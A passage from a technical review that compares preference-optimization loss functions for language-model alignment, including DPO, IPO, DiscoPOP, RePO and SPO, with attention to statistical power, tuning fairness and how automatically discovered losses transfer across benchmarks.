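| 2,000 prompts, direct comparison near 50% | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |

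The 256-prompt row is Tang and colleagues' simulated-judge test, in which even a doubling of the win rate from 6% to 12% would have been hard to detect. The 500-prompt row is the summarization test above, which would need about 12,600 posts to detect a one-point difference.

Both models answer the same prompts, so analyzing the results prompt by prompt makes a test more sensitive. If the outcomes for DPO and IPO differed on 8% of the 500 posts, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 5 points to 3.5. This analysis requires the individual judgments, which a table of win rates doesn't contain.

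More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. With $k$ runs per loss, the variance of the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{2s^2}{k}+\frac{v}{n},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, $n$ is the number of prompts and $v$ is the variance of the score difference across prompts. Suppose $s$ is one point. On AlpacaEval, the smallest detectable difference is then about 5 points with one run per loss and 3.9 with three. With only one run, a researcher can't estimate $s$ at all. The four random seeds in the Qwen experiments appear to cover repeated sampling of answers from one trained model, so they don't supply this estimate.

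### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test of margin losses would change only $f$ and keep the starting model, data, reference policy and treatment of length the same. Each loss needs its own search range for $\beta$, in stated units and wide enough that the best value isn't at the edge. The learning rate and $\beta$ need to be tuned together, since both affect how far the policy moves.

Because of over-optimization, the test should also compare the losses at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence for the 8B models. The pairwise methods reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

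After choosing the settings on one set of prompts, researchers should train new models with several random seeds and evaluate them on other prompts. They should state in advance the smallest difference they want to detect. To conclude that two losses perform equally well, they need the confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within that limit, since a nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small.

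If runs vary by one point, detecting a two-point difference on prompts like AlpacaEval's would take about ten runs per loss and 3,300 prompts. A search over six losses, six values of $\beta$ and three learning rates takes 108 runs, and ten new runs for each loss bring the total to 168. This would take 168 to 336 GPU-days at the training times Gorbatovski and colleagues report, compared with 651 for their whole study.

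## Searches for a better loss function

The tuned comparisons found little difference between DPO and IPO, but they tested only existing losses. If the choice of margin loss hardly matters, a search over many new losses should find little improvement. Two groups automated such searches in 2024, and other researchers designed new losses by hand in 2025.

### A language model proposes losses

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write loss functions as code. The prompt contained the code of known losses, including DPO, SLiC and IPO, and the score each had reached. GPT-4 replied with a rationale, a name and a new function. If the function passed basic tests, the researchers used it in place of the DPO loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 preference pairs. Each training run took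 half an hour on eight GPUs. They then measured the model on MT-Bench and gave the score to GPT-4, which proposed the next function. They evaluated about 100 functions this way.

Each function received all four log-probabilities of a pair, so GPT-4 could propose losses that depend on more than the margin. Of the seven functions Lu and colleagues list as best, three depend only on the pair's own margin. Another three also use the mean or spread of the margins in the batch, and one depends on whether the preferred response is already more likely.

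The highest MT-Bench score was 7.98, compared with 7.89 for DPO. This lead is weak evidence of a better loss, because two nearly identical losses differed by twice as much. In one of the searches, GPT-4 first proposed the logistic loss with a required margin of 0.1. At $\beta=0.05$, this shifts the scaled margin by 0.005 and changes the initial gradient by a quarter of a percent, so the loss is practically DPO, but it scored 7.71, or 0.18 points lower. If 100 equally good losses had independent noise in their scores, the best would exceed the average by about 2.5 standard deviations. GPT-4 also misread some of the feedback, describing the score of 7.71 as better than those of the hinge loss and IPO, which were 7.88 and 7.84.

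### The shape of DiscoPOP

The loss that Lu and colleagues named Discovered Preference Optimization (DiscoPOP) ranked only sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. They singled it out for its unusual shape and its results on other tests. It blends the logistic and exponential losses:

$$f(x)=\big(1-\sigma(x/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-x})+\sigma(x/\tau)\,e^{-x},\qquad \tau=0.05.$$

At $\beta=0.05$, $x/\tau$ is the unscaled margin $\rho$. The loss is nearly logistic for margins well below zero and nearly exponential for margins well above it. At zero the logistic loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1, so the loss has to rise as it switches from logistic to exponential, which creates a local minimum at $\rho=-2.4$ and a local maximum at $\rho=1.4$.

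DiscoPOP's loss has a slope of $+0.78$ at zero, which breaks Tang and colleagues' requirement that $f'(0)<0$. At the start of training, it therefore pushes every margin in the wrong direction. Training can still succeed. In a test on movie reviews, 92% of the training pairs ended above the loss's local maximum, perhaps because noisy steps carried some pairs over it and updates to shared weights moved others. The position of the maximum depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, it is at a margin of 7.2, and in the same test the model kept writing negative reviews instead of positive ones.

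Nonconvex losses can have sensible population minimizers, but this loss behaves oddly when annotators are closely divided. If 90% of them prefer one response, the expected loss is lowest at a scaled margin of 2.29, close to DPO's 2.20. If 60% do, the best margin is 0.78, almost twice DPO's 0.41. If they are evenly split, the expected loss is lowest at $+0.48$ and $-0.48$, so minimizing it makes the policy favor one response even though the annotators as a group don't.

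Lu and colleagues suggest that noisy pairs get caught at the local minimum. In the movie-review data, the two responses in a pair differed in sentiment score by an average of 0.98 when the pair's margin was between the local minimum and maximum, 1.14 when it was below the minimum, and 4.09 when it was above the maximum. (Their table swaps the last two figures, which contradicts their overall average of 3.86.) But any loss will tend to leave pairs with similar scores at small or negative margins, and Lu and colleagues report no such figures for DPO.

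A simpler loss from the same search, PADLL, multiplies the logistic loss by 0.9 when the margin is positive and by 0.45 when it is negative, so a wrongly ranked pair gets half the weight it would under a uniformly scaled logistic loss. DiscoPOP has a similar effect just outside its switching region, where its gradient is about twice as large for positive margins as for negative ones. Both losses did fairly well on the other tests, so this reweighting may be the useful part of DiscoPOP.

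### Results outside the search

The next table compares several of these losses on MT-Bench, which guided the search, and on two other tests. It includes two DPO models trained with the same recipe, one by Lu and colleagues and one published earlier by Hugging Face. DBAQL and AQFL are discovered losses that use batch statistics.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 against starting model, length-controlled | Summaries against human-preferred ones |
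|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, retrained | 7.89 | 12.8% | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| DPO, published model | 7.81 | 14.7% | 59.9% | – |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 14.8% | 65.2% | 87.6% |
| PADLL | 7.94 | 14.9% | 64.1% | 88.5% |
| AQFL | 7.93 | 15.6% | 64.4% | 85.0% |
| DBAQL | 7.98 | 11.4% | 54.4% | 84.7% |

On AlpacaEval 2, DiscoPOP scores 2.0 points higher than the retrained DPO model against GPT-4 and 1.8 points higher against the starting model. The two DPO models differ by 1.9 and 3.5 points on the same comparisons, so DiscoPOP's gain is about the size of the variation between two models trained with the same loss. On summarization, DiscoPOP scores slightly below DPO.

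DBAQL, the winner of the search, had the highest MT-Bench score but did worse than DPO on all the other tests in the table. Across the seven discovered losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and the AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-4 is only 0.14. Poor transfer is not limited to preference losses. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator of tasks in which an AI agent develops an algorithm on some datasets and researchers test it on others. The algorithms often did worse on the unseen datasets.

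These comparisons also did not tune DPO separately. The runs used $\beta=0.05$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, from a recipe designed for DPO. Only the movie-review test, which used the small model GPT-2 and scored its text with a sentiment classifier, varied $\beta$. In that test, DiscoPOP earned a somewhat higher reward than DPO for $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.1, but DiscoPOP's training collapsed at the largest values, 2.5 and 5.

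### A search on simulated robots

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, searched over the loss and the score inside the margin together. They replaced the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with a Bregman divergence between policies, generated by a convex function called a *mirror map*. At the optimum, the reward equals $\beta[s(\pi(y))-s(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))]$ plus a constant, where $s$ is an increasing function that depends on the mirror map. The argument of the loss becomes

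$$x=\beta\big[s(\pi(y_w))-s(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w))-s(\pi(y_l))+s(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\big].$$

Choosing $s=\log$ gives the usual scaled margin.

The researchers represented the functions with small neural networks and trained these networks with evolution strategies. In each round, they made 256 randomly perturbed versions of the objective, trained a policy with each, and moved the networks' parameters toward the versions whose policies earned more reward. A search of 256 rounds required training about 65,000 policies, which would take far too much compute with language models.

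The policies controlled a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk and now had to avoid using one leg. The preference data came from a target agent, which was trained for the new task and earned a reward of 3,900 on it, and the original agent, which earned 1,700. In the base data, every pair compared one agent with the other. In the noisy data, some of the labels were flipped. In the mixed-quality data, each recording came from either agent at random, so about a quarter of the pairs compared two recordings of the original agent. The table gives average rewards over 25 trained policies, after a hyperparameter search for each existing method on each dataset.

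| Objective | Base data | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| Learned on mixed quality, with reference policy | 3,736 | 3,202 | 3,488 | 2,253 |
| Learned on mixed quality, with supervised term | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 2,681 |
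| Learned on 30% flips, with supervised term | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

DPO and IPO were within 1.4 standard errors of each other except with 30% flips, where DPO did better. When Alfano and colleagues kept the reference policy and the logistic loss and searched only over mirror maps, the search led back to DPO. When they kept the reference policy but let the outer loss change, the objective learned on mixed-quality data beat DPO on that data by 436 points, about four standard errors. It also beat DPO on the other datasets, so the loss did matter after tuning in this setting.

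The existing methods also show a trade-off between handling flipped labels and handling mixed-quality data. A supervised term trains the model to copy the preferred recording. With flipped labels, the model sometimes copies the worse agent, but the term never pushes probability away from the better one. SimPO, which has no supervised stage or term, collapsed when 30% of the labels were flipped. On mixed-quality data, the supervised term is less useful because the preferred recording may itself be poor, and SimPO did best among the existing methods.

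A simplified version of the loss learned for mixed-quality data contains the reward term $1.7d+0.33d^2+0.36d^3$, where $d=\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$. Its gradient toward a larger $d$ grows from 1.7 at $d=0$ to 13 at $d=3$, whereas the logistic loss's gradient falls to a tenth of its initial strength over the same range. Alfano and colleagues conclude that a loss should keep raising the margin on pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

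The learned outer losses performed poorly on language models, which the researchers attribute to over-optimization. The robot data cover the possible behavior well, while preference data cover only a tiny part of possible text. The researchers therefore designed a new objective by hand, TA-MPO, which starts with supervised learning and gradually switches to a logistic loss. With its best schedule, TA-MPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 1.9 points below DPO's in one test and 1.0 and 1.1 points above it in two others. However, they tried three schedules for TA-MPO and only one setting for DPO, whose preference stage used a learning rate one hundredth as large. The language-model tests therefore provide little evidence that TA-MPO's loss is better than DPO's, and no evidence that the learned losses are better.

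### The hinge as a limit of the logistic loss

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss $\max(0,\gamma-M)$, where $\gamma$ is the required margin and $M$ is SimPO's margin, the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. This margin does not use a reference policy.

This is what SimPO's loss becomes as $\beta$ grows, if we divide it by $\beta$. Let $z=\gamma-M$. For positive $z$, taking $e^{\beta z}$ out of the logarithm gives

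$$\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})=z+\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{-\beta z}).$$

For negative $z$, the left side is already small. Both cases fit into one formula:

$$\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})=\max(0,z)+\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{-\beta|z|}).$$

The last term is at most $\log(2)/\beta$, so the two losses differ by at most 0.07 at $\beta=10$. Without dividing by $\beta$, the gradient grows in proportion to $\beta$. Wu and colleagues omit the division and rely on Adam to cancel the growth.

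Wu and colleagues present RePO as SimPO without $\beta$, but the required margin $\gamma$ plays the role of $1/\beta$, as it does in SLiC. The margin also can't be zero, because the expected loss on a pair would then be lowest at $M=0$ however large the majority preferring one response, and the model would learn nothing about which response people prefer. This undermines their theoretical argument for RePO, which concerns only the case $\gamma=0$, where the hinge loss is proportional to the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss (the largest convex function that never exceeds it).

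RePO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was higher than SimPO's on all four models, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. All four gains are smaller than the 3.2 points that a comparison of this size can reliably detect, and Wu and colleagues report no error bars. We would also expect a tie in the limit of large $\beta$, because SimPO's performance leveled off as they raised $\beta$ to 10.

Applying the hinge loss to DPO's margin instead tests the normalized SLiC loss, which Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include in their comparison. The next table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

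| Loss and margin | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, raw log-probabilities, with supervised term (SLiC-HF) | 33.9% | 65.1% |
| Logistic, DPO's margin | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| Hinge, DPO's margin | 50.3% | 73.8% |
| Logistic, SimPO's margin | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| Hinge, SimPO's margin (RePO) | 57.7% | 73.6% |

For a fixed margin, replacing the logistic loss with the hinge changes the score by 1.2 to 3.4 points. On Llama, the scores of the three hinge losses differ by up to 24 points, so the shape of the hinge doesn't explain SLiC-HF's low score.

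Even the smaller gains may reflect tuning. Wu and colleagues list three values of $\beta$ for DPO, the smallest of which is 0.01, and four values of $\gamma$ for RePO, and they report searching learning rates for every method. But their DPO and SLiC-HF scores on this Llama model are identical to those that Kim and colleagues took from earlier papers, so they probably didn't run a new search for these baselines. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched on an 8B Llama model and found that the best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.003, which is below Wu and colleagues' range. RePO's own score rose and then fell as $\gamma$ increased, so a loss with a flat tail still needs tuning.

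### A loss with a finite target

Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, objects that DPO keeps raising the margin, although the optimal policy for a finite reward has a finite margin. The objection holds only when all labels on a pair agree. Tan's alternative, stable preference optimization (SPO), uses the margin loss

$$f(x)=-x\,e^{-x},\qquad f'(x)=(x-1)\,e^{-x}.$$

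This loss is lowest at $x=1$, like IPO's squared loss, but beyond that point its slope rises briefly and then shrinks. Its curvature ratio is 2, so near the reference policy it regularizes four times as strongly as DPO at the same $\beta$. For majorities of 60%, 90% and 99%, the best scaled margins are 0.10, 0.52 and 0.89. These margins grow faster with the majority than IPO's and more slowly than DPO's.

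SPO also applies the same function to the drop in the rejected response's log-probability, with its own scale $\alpha$. The full loss therefore sets a target for each response's log-ratio. On a unanimous pair, the targets are $-1/\alpha$ for the rejected response and $1/\beta-1/\alpha$ for the preferred one. With $\alpha=\beta$, the preferred response ends as likely as it began. The added term can limit how far both responses' probabilities fall together.

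For $\beta<1$, the gradient of SPO's margin term with respect to $\pi(y_l)$ grows without limit as the rejected response becomes very unlikely, although Tan argues that SPO avoids the large gradients DPO has in this case. The gradient grows because $e^{-x}$ is proportional to $\pi(y_l)^\beta$ when the other probabilities are fixed, so it shrinks more slowly than $1/\pi(y_l)$ grows. For $x>2$, it is larger than DPO's. SPO is also more sensitive to wrong labels. At $x=-3$, the gradient of its margin term with respect to $x$ is 80 times as large as at the start of training, while DPO's less than doubles.

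With GPT-4 as the judge, SPO beat DPO in 56.5% of comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B and 53.7% on Llama 3 8B. Tan doesn't report the number of prompts, the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, or any tuning for either method. If there were 500 prompts, the standard error would be 2.2 points, so the Llama result could easily be due to chance. The Qwen result would be harder to attribute to chance, but it could come from either the extra term or a difference in regularization strength.

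### No common shape

The table compares $-f'(x)$, which measures how strongly each loss pushes the margin up. The SPO row covers only the margin term. The learned robot loss is a function of $d$ instead of $x$.

| Loss | $-3$ | $0$ | $1$ | $3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| DiscoPOP | 0.95 | −0.78 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| PADLL | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 before the corner, 0 after | 0 |
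| SPO | 80 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Learned on mixed-quality robot data | 9.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 13 |

The losses that did well on language models all have a small or zero slope at large margins, but so does DPO's. They differ in how they weight wrongly ranked pairs. PADLL gives these pairs less weight than DPO does, while SPO gives them far more. The one loss whose slope gets steeper as the margin grows gave the clearest gain over DPO on robots but performed poorly on text.
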